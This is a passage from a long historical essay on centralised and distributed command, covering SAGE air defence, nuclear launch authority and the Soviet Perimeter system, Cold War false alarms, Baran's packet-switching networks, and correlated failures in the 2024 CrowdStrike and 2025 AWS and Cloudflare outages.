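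His clearest example of the danger in this outlook comes from the Vietnam War. In Operation Igloo White, from 1967 to 1972, the Air Force scattered sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos, North Vietnam's supply route to the south. When a sensor picked up engine noise, heat or the smell of urine, a moving shape appeared on a screen in Thailand, and computers directed aircraft to bomb that square of the map. The operation cost about $1 billion a year. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 35,000 trucks, but a Senate report found that the number it claimed for a single year greatly exceeded the number the US embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. The guerrillas had learned to fool the sensors with tape recordings and bags of urine, so some of the movement on the operators' screens was false.

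### Who wanted a central computer?

In a statement on the Computer History Museum's *Paul Edwards* page, Edwards writes that "the initiative lay with scientists and engineers", not with the generals. He says they supplied a vision of automated command as well as the machines.

SAGE's computer began in 1944 as a controller for a flight simulator. Jay Forrester, the engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who led the project, switched to a digital design in about 1946 and called the machine Whirlwind. It cost around $5 million, at least ten times as much as most other computers of the period. The Navy, which was funding it, began to lose interest. Forrester looked for other uses, and by 1948 his group had drawn up a 15-year, $2 billion plan for military computers. The Navy was about to cut Whirlwind's budget to roughly a tenth when the Soviet bomb made air defence more urgent.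 George Valley, an MIT professor advising the Air Force, heard about the machine and adopted it.

Many Air Force leaders were reluctant because their strategy was to destroy Soviet bombers on the ground, and a force that expected to strike first had little need to defend its own cities. Rozee (2015), in *The Air Force Goes Digital*, adds that large parts of the service would have preferred a rival system from the University of Michigan, which updated the existing defences with analogue equipment and suited Air Force traditions better. Edwards describes what followed as "mutual orientation", in which the engineers taught officers what computers could do and the officers' funding steered the engineers towards air defence. The Air Force eventually became the leading advocate of computers in the US armed forces.

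Volmar accepts much of this sequence but rejects the idea that a coherent vision explains it. He uses the "garbage can" model of organisations, which the social scientists Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed in 1972. In this model, problems, solutions, people and occasions for a decision arrive separately, whereas in the usual account someone notices a problem, looks for solutions and picks one. People may match a solution to a problem mainly because both are under discussion at the same time and someone energetic is promoting the match. Afterwards, the organisation describes the result as if it had been the plan all along.

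Whirlwind was a solution of this kind. Norman Kristy, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, visited SAGE sites in 1963 and reported a common saying that engineers had designed the system backwards. A large new computer needed a use while air defence needed a better way to process data. Volmar goes further and argues that the Air Force did not know it wanted digital computers until it had them. He also warns against writing as if a large bureaucracy could want things the way a person does.

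The two historians disagree about how much the political vision explains. Edwards argues that Cold War ideas about a closed, manageable world shaped the machines, and that the machines strengthened those ideas. Volmar attributes SAGE to bureaucratic processes too complex for the participants to understand, and rejects enthusiasm for technology or politics as the explanation. He also objects to Edwards and others counting SAGE's benefits to industry as a success, because nobody in the Air Force paid for the system with that aim.

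Edwards and Volmar also disagree about language. Edwards credits the engineers with inventing a language of automated command and control, but Volmar found no source before 1958 that called SAGE a "command-and-control system". The official dictionary of military terms did not define the phrase in 1958 but did in 1962, when SAGE was already running. If Volmar is right, people attached part of the vision to SAGE afterwards. But Forrester's 1948 plan proposed using computers for missile guidance, logistics and directing forces in real time, so the idea seems to be older than the phrase.

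Volmar better explains why the Air Force ended up with this particular system. He also points out factual mistakes in Edwards's book, including a tendency to confuse SAGE with its computer. But his garbage can model is hard to test, since almost any untidy decision can be made to fit it, and he says he uses it to organise the history, not to prove a theory. Edwards's account of the political appeal of central, automated command better explains why the idea survived so many disappointing results.

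### Jamming, missiles and a false firing command

Earnest called SAGE "a marvelous technological solution to the wrong problem". In his first week at Lincoln Laboratory, he asked a radar specialist what the system would do if an enemy jammed it, and the specialist answered "we shut down". Earnest said SAGE could not track bombers that both transmitted radio noise and dropped chaff, strips of material that clutter a radar screen. Engineers later added partial remedies. He also found that nobody had specified what size or kind of bomber attack the system had to defeat, so there was no standard for judging whether it had failed.

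Edwards adds that the Air Force fudged many of its tests to hide such weaknesses. Earnest was speaking some 40 years after the events, and no war ever tested SAGE, so his and Edwards's verdict that it would have failed remains a judgement. Volmar, who is critical of Edwards elsewhere, thinks this part of his critique holds. Winkler (1997), however, in *Searching the Skies*, a history for the Air Force, counts the defence against bombers among the American advantages in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Even if SAGE would have performed badly, it may have had some deterrent value, because Soviet planners could not be sure of its weakness.

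The larger problem was that the Soviet Union invested in long-range missiles instead of a large bomber fleet, and SAGE could not stop a missile. Missiles could also destroy SAGE before any bombers arrived. The Air Defense Command's official history, *Command and Control Planning*, says that the direction centres dominated the landscape and that a handful of missiles could cripple the defence.

Their location made this worse. According to Earnest, MIT had recommended putting the computers underground, but the Pentagon considered this too expensive. The Air Defense Command then placed many centres on bases of the Strategic Air Command, which operated the nuclear bombers, partly because those bases had the best officers' clubs. The bases were also the first places the Soviet Union would attack. *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968), a manual for SAGE's backup system, confirms that missiles aimed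 at the bomber bases would probably have destroyed many direction centres as well.

Some of SAGE's safeguards created new hazards, as Perrow's theory would predict. Earnest led the team that checked whether the Bomarc, an anti-aircraft missile with a nuclear warhead, could launch by accident. Two telephone lines connected the computer to each launch site, and a device switched to the second if the first failed. If both failed, the device amplified the noise on the line into a random stream of digits, which would contain a firing command after a little over two minutes on average. A launch also needed a direction, a speed and an altitude within a short time, so the missile would almost certainly rise into firing position and then stop. Two weeks after Earnest's team reported this, a missile near Washington rose into firing position and stopped. A simple repair made the device shut down if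 the second line was bad.

### Backup without a single centre

The Air Force first tried to protect SAGE by making its centres stronger. In 1958, it began cancelling less important sites to pay for "super combat centers", which would have newer computers and lie hundreds of feet underground. When it suspended the programme in late 1959, digging had started only at North Bay. The bunker there eventually received the old vacuum-tube computers.

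It then turned to dispersal. Under a 1962 plan called Back-Up Interceptor Control (BUIC), crews at selected radar stations would take over if missiles destroyed the local direction centre before the bombers came. The crews worked by hand at first, but from the mid-1960s the stations received transistor computers smaller and more advanced than SAGE's. By 1972, twelve stations with the latest model were working alongside the six remaining SAGE centres. Volmar reports that this was enough to direct the interceptor force, which was by then much smaller.

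BUIC gave up some of the advantages of a large centre for a better chance that part of the system would survive an attack. In the same years, Paul Baran at RAND was designing a communications network with no centre. The change in air defence came partly from cheaper, smaller electronics. In the mid-1950s, a computer that could track a sector's aircraft filled a building, so the Air Force had little choice but to concentrate the work in a few places. By the late 1960s, the Air Force could put such a computer at a radar station.

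Edwards had the impression, from the only source he had found, that Soviet air defence was extremely decentralised, with each unit shooting at whatever it saw. The evidence is thin, but if he was right, one of the world's most centralised states chose a looser system than the United States did, and defence against bombers did not in itself require a central computer.

### What other systems took from SAGE

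SAGE's technical achievements are much less in doubt than its military value. Its engineers made magnetic-core memory practical, sent digital data over ordinary telephone lines, and let operators work directly with graphics on a screen. They linked pairs of computers so that one could continue when the other failed. The first working program, the largest anyone had written, had about a quarter of a million lines of code. Installing it took 70 programmers at the first site, 40 at the second, and 15 at later ones. Wong estimated that the System Development Corporation, which RAND created to write the software, trained more than 2,000 programmers, many of whom went on to other companies.

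Civilian systems soon used these methods. IBM applied them to SABRE, the airline reservation system it built with American Airlines. The name originally stood for Semi-Automatic Business Research Environment. MITRE, which MIT had set up to continue the work on SAGE, later helped design computers for civil air traffic control. That task resembled SAGE's in many ways, except that the pilots cooperated with being tracked. These benefits were real, but SAGE may not have been a good way to obtain them, since the government might have supported computing more cheaply without building an air defence system around it.

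The armed forces also copied SAGE, with less success. According to Edwards, they were building about 25 other computerised command systems by the 1960s. Earnest thought that the glowing blue consoles had persuaded visiting officers and members of Congress that this was how to run a war. He judged that most of the successors did not work, though the satellite control system was one of a few exceptions. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, also came to use computers to warn of a missile attack, and their failures later raised fears of an accidental nuclear war.

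## Nuclear command and the conflict between "always" and "never"

NORAD's warning computers were part of a nuclear command system that had to meet two demands. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and must never work otherwise, whether through an accident, a theft or an officer acting alone. The political scientist Peter Feaver, who studied civilian control of the American arsenal in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), called this the "always/never dilemma". Scott Sagan, also a political scientist, wrote that politicians had in effect asked the US nuclear commands "to do the impossible" (quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

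The demands conflict because most measures that help with one make the other harder to meet. A crew can fire an armed missile within minutes, but a crew that had lost its discipline could do the same. Weapons stored in pieces under guard are much safer, but an enemy might destroy them before anyone can assemble them. The Soviet Union began near the second extreme. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Soviet industry stored and assembled the weapons for the first decade and handed them to the armed forces only when necessary. Even the early ballistic missiles stood on duty without warheads. That changed in the second half of the 1960s, when silo-based missiles could be ready much faster and their crews took custody of them fully armed.

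Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), add a third demand, that civilians must control nuclear weapons far more strictly than conventional ones. This can make "always" and "never" harder to reconcile, because the civilians may be out of reach when the military needs an order.

### Locks, pairs and advance orders

Coded locks, the two-person rule and advance delegation each distribute authority differently.

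| Measure | What it centralises | What it disperses | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded lock | The decision, in whoever holds the codes | Custody of the weapons | "Always": the code may not arrive |
| Two-person rule | Nothing | The power to stop, to each of the two | "Always": one person can block a valid order |
| Advance delegation | The conditions for use, which the leader sets beforehand | The decision that those conditions hold | "Never", and civilian control |

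A coded lock, or permissive action link, keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code, so a unit can guard and move a bomb it cannot set off. How far the lock centralises the decision depends on who holds the codes. Bruce Blair, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) that the American and Russian military establishments had custody of every code needed to order an all-out attack, contrary to the common belief that the presidents held them. If so, the locks restrained the lower ranks but not the top commanders, who were bound only by law and discipline.

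The two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together in any task that could lead to a weapon's use. In an American missile launch centre, for example, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Neither officer has a say in whether the country goes to war, but each can prevent a launch by doing nothing. But missile officers train to carry out any valid order, unlike the carrier sailors who can halt flights.

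The rule is a small example of multi-party authorisation, which requires a set number of independent key holders to consent to an action. The United States has never applied it to the president, who can order a nuclear strike alone. The Soviet Union apparently came closer to applying it to its leader. Podvig believes that the general secretary of the Communist Party had to hold a conference call with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, the high command of the armed forces. He considers it almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone, although no reliable source confirms exactly who had to take part. Both countries built the strict chain of command that Winner expected, but they apparently differed in how many people it took to order a launch.

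### Why a central system needed delegates

If only the president can order retaliation, the president is a single point of failure. An enemy may be able to disable the whole arsenal by killing the president or cutting the communication lines, an attack strategists call decapitation. Stricter central control makes such an attack more tempting, so American leaders who wanted to keep the decision for themselves also had to arrange for someone else to make it if they were killed or cut off.

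In a top-secret authorisation of 22 May 1957, President Eisenhower allowed the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances when there was no time for a decision by the president or a successor. He told his defence secretary that he had written parts of the instructions himself, and asked him to make sure the commanders all understood them the same way. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders had authority to launch nuclear weapons at some time between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

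Some plans went well beyond defence. Project Furtherance provided in certain circumstances for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of the two countries and ruling out a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

Feaver and Geers compare delegation with the alternatives. The legal line of succession runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet, and a nuclear attack could kill most of them. Few of the survivors would know the war plans. Command could instead pass automatically down the military hierarchy, but that might be unconstitutional, and the country could end up with several acting presidents as communications failed and recovered. A network built to survive every possible attack would cost too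 much and might be impossible to build. Delegation costs almost nothing by comparison and has a firmer legal basis. A president can also make it as narrow as he likes and revoke it once communications return.

Delegation undoes some of the protection that coded locks provide. A commander who may have to act without the president needs everything required to issue a valid order. He could therefore issue an unauthorised one, and nobody below him could tell the difference. His instructions must also leave room for judgement, because they have to cover situations that their writers can barely imagine. Curtis LeMay, the general who led the Strategic Air Command (SAC), told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet bombers massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. He was planning to strike first, whereas the usual argument for delegation was that the president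 might be unable to respond.

Feaver and Geers find the case for delegation stronger for defensive weapons, such as SAGE's Bomarc missiles. Those weapons are useful only for a few minutes, and because they would mostly explode over the United States and Canada, a mistake might be less likely to start a war. In an essay for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Giles David Arceneaux argues that states endanger stability when they delegate the use of nuclear weapons to lower-level commanders early in a crisis.

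Feaver and Geers say the public does not know how much American delegation survives. The government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of it in 1976, but Blair wrote that versions had lasted until at least the mid-1980s and presumably continued. The United States also developed the ability to respond while an attack is under way, before the enemy destroys most of its forces, their command system and perhaps the president (Winnefeld 2019). This reduces its reliance on delegates but leaves very little time to find out whether the attack is real.

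### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union tried to gain time by separating preparation from launch. According to Podvig, its launch system physically could not carry out an order to fire in peacetime. If satellites or radars reported an attack, the leaders could send a "preliminary command" that opened the channels for a later order. Because this command launched nothing, they could send it on fairly weak evidence. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and even then the leaders could choose not to respond. The designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

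The danger was that the leaders might die while they waited. Perimeter, which went on combat duty in 1985, was one of the backups against this. Its command missiles broadcast launch orders as they flew, so an order could reach the silos even if the enemy had destroyed the normal chain of command.

Blair revealed the system in a newspaper article in October 1993, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In his account, the General Staff activated a special radio station by sending it part of the unlock codes. If the station's equipment then detected nearby nuclear explosions and lost contact with the General Staff, it formed a launch order and sent it to the command missiles. These launched automatically and passed the order to nuclear missiles across the Soviet Union, whose crews did not have to do anything. The station needed only a small team, to carry out certain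 mechanical procedures. The Soviet Union had tested the last part of this chain on 13 November 1984, when a command missile relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area in Kamchatka. US intelligence tracked both launches.

Historians mainly disagree about whether the sensors could trigger a launch without a human decision. For *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed several people likely to know. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, said that he and his staff had designed a trigger that responded to light, radiation and seismic shock. His director and a senior party official approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, apparently then chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized". Yet Korobushin himself had told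 Hines about the system months earlier.

Other interviewees also contradicted one another. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) report in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had explored automatic systems but found them too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said the armed forces had deployed the trigger but would have switched it on only in a crisis.

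Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, described a larger role for the human officers. In a tribute to him in West Hawaii Today (2012), the journalist David Hoffman calls the system "partially automatic" and describes buried concrete bunkers where a handful of duty officers might have had to decide whether to retaliate. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* relays a similar account from *Wired*, in which the system first looked for signs of a nuclear attack and then checked its links to the General Staff. If the links still worked and no more signs of attack appeared for between 15 minutes and an hour, it shut down. If the links were dead, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in the bunker, who might be a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.

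Documents also suggest that the system was not fully automatic. Podvig cites Soviet papers from the 1980s that discuss switching on an automatic mode during high tension and warning the adversary about it. The papers indicate that the leaders did not support the idea and that the system never operated that way. They seem more reliable than the interviews, in which former officials were recalling secret work years later. It is still unknown how much freedom the officers in the bunker had. Blair's team with its "mechanical procedures" and Hoffman's duty officers may even be the same people, since someone who has to perform a step can also refuse to.

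On this reading, Perimeter was more like American delegation than its nickname suggests. Blair made the same comparison, describing the American version as having less gadgetry and more widely distributed authority. In both countries, the command system kept the decision at the top in peacetime but would have passed it to much lower-ranking people in a war.

*Perimeter, again* reports from the *Wired* article that Yarynich and another insider also said the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. They argued that a leader who was sure of retaliation would not have to act on an uncertain warning. That purpose may help explain why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Yarynich thought the secrecy was stupid, because the system was supposed to deter an enemy. But Surikov told Hines that well-informed Soviet officials doubted their forces could survive an attack and respond effectively,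 and therefore preferred to strike first. If many leaders shared that doubt, Perimeter can't have reassured them much.

Neither Perimeter nor the locks offered much protection against the leaders themselves. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, the coup raised the possibility of losing control of nuclear weapons at the top. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told the Los Angeles Times (1991) at the time that people usually worried about losing control from below, to terrorists or a mad commander.

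### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

A false warning threatens the "never" demand differently, because everyone may follow the rules and still respond to an attack that is not happening. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, examined a series of such warnings.

On 9 November 1979, someone accidentally fed data from a test scenario into NORAD's live computers, which showed a mass attack. NORAD had been testing software on the same system it used for real warnings. It later built a separate test facility for $16 million.

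The false alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty component in a communications computer. NORAD continually sent messages to other command posts to test the lines. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, usually with zeros for the number of missiles, and the component began replacing the zeros with other digits. Podvig (2023) reconstructs the events from declassified documents in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*. A 47-cent chip had inserted the digit 2 at random, though he notes that this does not explain every number that appeared.

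At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty controller had ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported a minute later that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews soon shut down the engines but stayed on board. The screen then showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's screen also began to show an attack. Officers there called a conference at 2:39 and raised it to a more serious level ten minutes later. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended at 2:57, about half an hour after the first false reading.

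NORAD put its computers back into the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, and on 6 June the false attack reappeared. SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft. This time, the conference found that there was no attack just four minutes after the first false display, but SAC kept its own alert going for another 13 minutes.

The officers at SAC and the Pentagon had one display that showed data directly from some of the satellites and radars, and another that showed NORAD's analysis. The direct data showed no sign of an attack, and NORAD repeatedly said the same. Podvig finds it hard to explain why the officers nevertheless raised the conference to a higher level. Officially, they did so to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but he considers this explanation far too generous. He thinks the officers followed their checklists instead of their judgement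 because the checklists had no option for an officer who simply did not trust the display.

NORAD responded partly by adding central control. GAO reports that only NORAD's commander in chief could now release outgoing warnings. NORAD also changed the test messages, added software checks and installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts. The display may be the most revealing change, because staff at the centre of the warning system had previously been unable to see what their own computers were sending.

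These measures addressed the known faults, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events had not stopped. Standardisation had caused other problems, because in 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had required NORAD to use the military's standard command computers, which were not designed for real-time work. GAO blamed this decision and fragmented management for years of delay, but not for the false alarms.

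In the best-known Soviet false alarm, on the night of 26 September 1983, early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, checked for visual confirmation of the launches, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. He apparently also reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, although Podvig cautions that the story is more complicated.

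The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war may be too strong. Under the procedure Podvig describes, the Soviet leaders would still have had to send the preliminary command, wait for explosions and then decide to launch. But relations with the United States were extremely tense that autumn, and nobody can be sure that the leaders would have followed the procedure. Petrov judged for himself what a real attack would look like, which the American officers' checklists had not encouraged them to do.

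### Sagan's test of the accident theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used American incidents of this kind to compare Perrow's theory with the high-reliability view. He derived predictions from each and examined the Cuban missile crisis, the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed bomber near Thule in Greenland, and the false warnings of 1979 and 1980. American nuclear command should have been a favourable case for high reliability, because it had money, backup systems, strict discipline and leaders who badly wanted to avoid an accident. Sagan nevertheless found many more dangerous incidents than its record suggested, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. The 1980 alarms, for example, came from messages meant to make NORAD's communications more dependable. Sagan also argued that military organisations had interests of their own, which led them to conceal mistakes and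 kept them from learning.

Todd La Porte, one of the researchers who had studied the aircraft carriers, replied in 1994 in "A Strawman Speaks Up". He objected that Sagan had attributed to the high-reliability researchers a theory they had never proposed. They had described how a few organisations achieved unusual safety, but had not promised that others could prevent accidents by copying them. This defence is reasonable, but it means the research offers less assurance that a nuclear command system is safe.

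Near misses are also ambiguous evidence. Perrow's supporters can cite the warning system's failure on 3 June 1980, but his critics can reply that people found the mistake before anyone launched a weapon. Sagan's cases support Perrow's point about safeguards, but they can't show how close any of these incidents came to war.

### Human control and AI

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out a fully automatic launch system like the one Surikov said he had designed. But it is a political statement with no means of verification, and it covers only the last step in a long process. Earlier in that process, computers help determine which signals count as missiles and what officers see on their screens.

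In June 1980, humans made every important decision, and they still took half an hour to end an alarm that the sensor data contradicted from the start. Writing about the incident a year before the Lima meeting, Podvig concluded that keeping a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". He asks readers to imagine that the false numbers had been an assessment from a sophisticated AI system. The officers could have phoned NORAD as they did in 1980, but NORAD might not have known how the system reached its conclusion. Bainbridge had warned of the same problem in automated plants.

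AI could also help. Software that compared NORAD's messages with the satellite and radar data might have detected the contradiction immediately. Podvig is not sure that AI is fundamentally different from older technology, and he thinks the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more. Officers who expect an attack at any minute will tend to interpret an ambiguous display as an attack, whatever technology produced the display.

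A country's launch policy determines how much damage a false warning can do. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way, and a 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig reads this as clearly allowing a launch based only on early-warning data, but he suspects that it is partly meant to keep adversaries guessing and that the underlying procedures have changed little. Under the older Soviet approach, a person waited for nuclear explosions, which are much harder to mistake than early-warning data. Winnefeld similarly argues that an option to delay the response would make everyone safer. This works only if leaders believe that their weapons and chain of command will survive the delay.

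## Networks built without a centre, and how central points returned

While the US Air Force was building SAGE around a few exposed centres, it was also funding RAND Corporation research on networks without a centre. In *On Distributed Communications* (1964), Paul Baran, an electrical engineer at RAND, described a system that would let several hundred military stations keep communicating after an enemy attack. The internet later used his main idea for a different purpose.

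### Three layouts and a simulated attack

Baran compared three layouts. In a centralised network, every station has a line to one hub, and an enemy who destroys the hub cuts every station off from the others. A decentralised network joins several of these stars together, so the enemy has to destroy a few hubs instead of one. In a distributed network, each station has lines to several neighbours, like the knots in a fishing net, and no station is a hub.

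He counted a station as surviving only if it escaped destruction and could still reach the largest group of remaining stations. He treated smaller groups as lost, even if they were undamaged, because they could not act with the rest.

He also measured how many links a network had by its "redundancy level". Level one meant the fewest links that could join all the stations, and level three meant three times as many. In a large grid, the level is the number of links per station. Each link joins two stations, so a station at level three has about six neighbours.

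Baran then simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations, 18 on each side, giving every station the same probability of destruction. If an attack destroys half the stations, no design can leave more than half of them in contact. At redundancy level three, the grid came very close to that limit even under heavy attack, and links beyond level three or four added little. The network broke apart quickly once destruction passed a threshold.

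An enemy could try to cut the grid in two instead. Baran calculated that a better than 90% chance of severing a line of 32 links would require 288 weapons, or nine per link, if each weapon had an even chance of destroying its target. The links could also be cheap, because with all the stations working, the network lost little even when each link was out of service about half the time.

These results depended on the stations being able to find any surviving path. Baran also tested a more common arrangement, in which engineers chose three separate paths in advance for each pair of stations. It performed much worse, because an attack could break all three while other routes remained open.

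### Routing without a control room

To find the surviving paths, Baran proposed cutting all traffic into standard "message blocks" of perhaps 1,024 bits. Each block would carry its sender's address, its destination and a handover number, which started at zero and rose by one each time a station passed the block on.

Every station kept a table with a row for each other station and a column for each of its own links. If a block from station E arrived on link 1 with a handover number of 7, the table recorded E as seven steps away by that link. A station sending a block to E used the link with the lowest number in E's row. If that link was busy or destroyed, the station used the next best without waiting, so Baran called the method "hot-potato" routing.

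The tables also had to adjust after damage. When a new handover number differed from the recorded one, the station moved its entry part of the way towards the new value. Suppose the entry for E is 7, then a link breaks and blocks from E now take 11 steps. If the station closes half the gap each time, the entry rises to 9, then 10, and soon another link looks better. Partial adjustment also limits the harm from one wrong reading.

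A simulated network of 49 stations, starting with blank tables, was routing traffic efficiently within a second of simulated time. The average path was close to the shortest possible, and the links could run at about half their capacity before paths became much longer. No station had a view of the whole network, but all of them used the same block format and routing rule, so a mistake in either would have been present at every station.

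AT&T, which ran most of the US long-distance telephone network, opposed the plan. Baran recalled in later interviews that its engineers, who were used to working with analogue voice circuits, told him the system could not work, and that the company did not want to help create a competitor. He had expected some of this, and in his memorandum he asked readers not to dismiss the idea as impractically complicated before reading the details. The Air Force never built the network.

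The internet grew out of ARPANET, which the Pentagon's research agency started in 1969 mainly so that researchers at different sites could share computers. ARPANET used packet switching but did not adopt Baran's military aim or his dense grid of links. Living Internet's *Packet Switching* notes that the British scientist Donald Davies invented the technique independently a few years after Baran. The common claim that the internet was built to survive a nuclear war probably comes from the history of Baran's network, which was meant to survive one.

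### Why central points came back

Central points returned partly because sharing equipment saves money. Baran's own memorandum argued that many users could share a network more cheaply than each could build one, especially if they used it only now and then. Cloud companies apply the same reasoning to computers. Their customers' busiest hours do not all coincide, so a shared pool needs fewer spare machines. Baran's stations would have shared links without sharing a control room, but a cloud company manages the pool its customers share.

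Websites also share services for security. Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors and filters out hostile traffic. When it learns of a new kind of attack, it can protect all its customers together, but only if its instructions reach every machine quickly. Cloudflare reports in *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for preventing further outages, that a new security rule reaches 90% of its servers within seconds.

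Names and identities are harder to decentralise than routing. The Domain Name System has a single authoritative list, and a sign-in service likewise needs one reliable record of who may sign in. A router can send a message around a broken cable, but rerouting does not help if the list or record is wrong.

Baran had identified the condition that these shared services break. Baran (1962), in *On Distributed Communications Networks*, an earlier paper on the design, explained that adding spare parts can give an exponential gain in reliability, provided that the parts fail independently. If each of n copies has a probability p of being out of service, and nothing links their failures, the probability that all are out is pⁿ. With three copies and p = 1%, that is one in a million. Now add a shared fault, with probability c, that disables every copy:

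P(all copies fail) = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

If c is only 0.1%, the result rises to about one in a thousand, and a fourth copy makes almost no difference. Engineers call failures that share a cause "correlated failures".

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed a very large number of its customers' Windows computers at once. The update was for CrowdStrike's Falcon software, which runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and receives frequent updates about new methods of attack.

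CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a file that defined 21 input fields for a certain kind of check, when the code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for months because every earlier update and every test had allowed any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. The new update required the software to compare the 21st value. A checking program approved the update because it was also written to expect 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the software tried to read beyond the end of the list of 20 values, and Windows crashed.

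A CrowdStrike update put computers at risk if they were online between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC, according to the company's statement in Bizz Buzz's *CrowdStrike* (2024). In those 78 minutes, the update disabled more than 8.5 million machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that television stations went off the air and hospitals cancelled appointments.

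Thousands of organisations owned these computers, but one supplier, CrowdStrike, could change all of them at once, so they could fail together without a central machine failing. CrowdStrike later began releasing such updates in stages and let customers choose when to receive them.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

A failure in the northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud company, began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted more than 14 hours. It started in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use for their own records.

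AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how the database lost its address. A program called the Planner regularly produced plans listing the machines that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, ran in separate zones and wrote those plans into the Domain Name System. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the new plan with its old one. The other Enactor then deleted that plan as obsolete, which left DynamoDB's regional address empty and in a state that none of the Enactors could repair.

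Running three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of one, but it also made this interaction possible. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and had restored the address by 2:25 a.m. The outage nevertheless continued for almost 12 hours, because other systems had fallen behind:

1. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, tracked its physical machines through "leases" that it renewed with the help of DynamoDB. Many leases expired while the database was unreachable. When it returned, EC2 tried to renew so many that the attempts timed out and joined the queue again. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming work and restarted some of the management machines.
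2. New servers could then start, but a backlog delayed the settings they needed to communicate.
3. Automatic health checks failed on some of these servers and removed working capacity from the load balancers, which spread traffic among machines. Engineers switched off part of this safeguard at 9:36 a.m.

Servers that were already running kept working, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach those copies. Identity systems spread some of the problems to other regions, where some customers could not sign in to manage their services. Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries for certain users anywhere in the world because a defect made it look up their permissions in Virginia. Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was disrupted for hours.

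### Cloudflare, November 2025

On 18 November 2025, a single file stopped most of Cloudflare's core traffic, even though the company has data centres in hundreds of cities and should be able to lose one with little effect.

Cloudflare's (2025) own account of that day begins with a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The company was gradually updating a database that generated a list of traits for detecting bots (automated visitors). After the change, the query that built the list also returned duplicates. The software that handled web traffic had room for 200 traits and normally used about 60. When the list exceeded 200, the software failed and visitors saw error pages.

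Every five minutes, the database produced a new list and Cloudflare sent it to the whole network. At first, only some parts of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad lists alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's machines, happened to go down too. Core traffic was largely back by 14:30, after they stopped sending out the bad list and replaced it with an older one.

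The failure also disabled tools that people needed to respond to it. Cloudflare's login page used the company's own test for telling people from bots, and the test was down, so customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings. Cloudflare's security systems also slowed down its staff.

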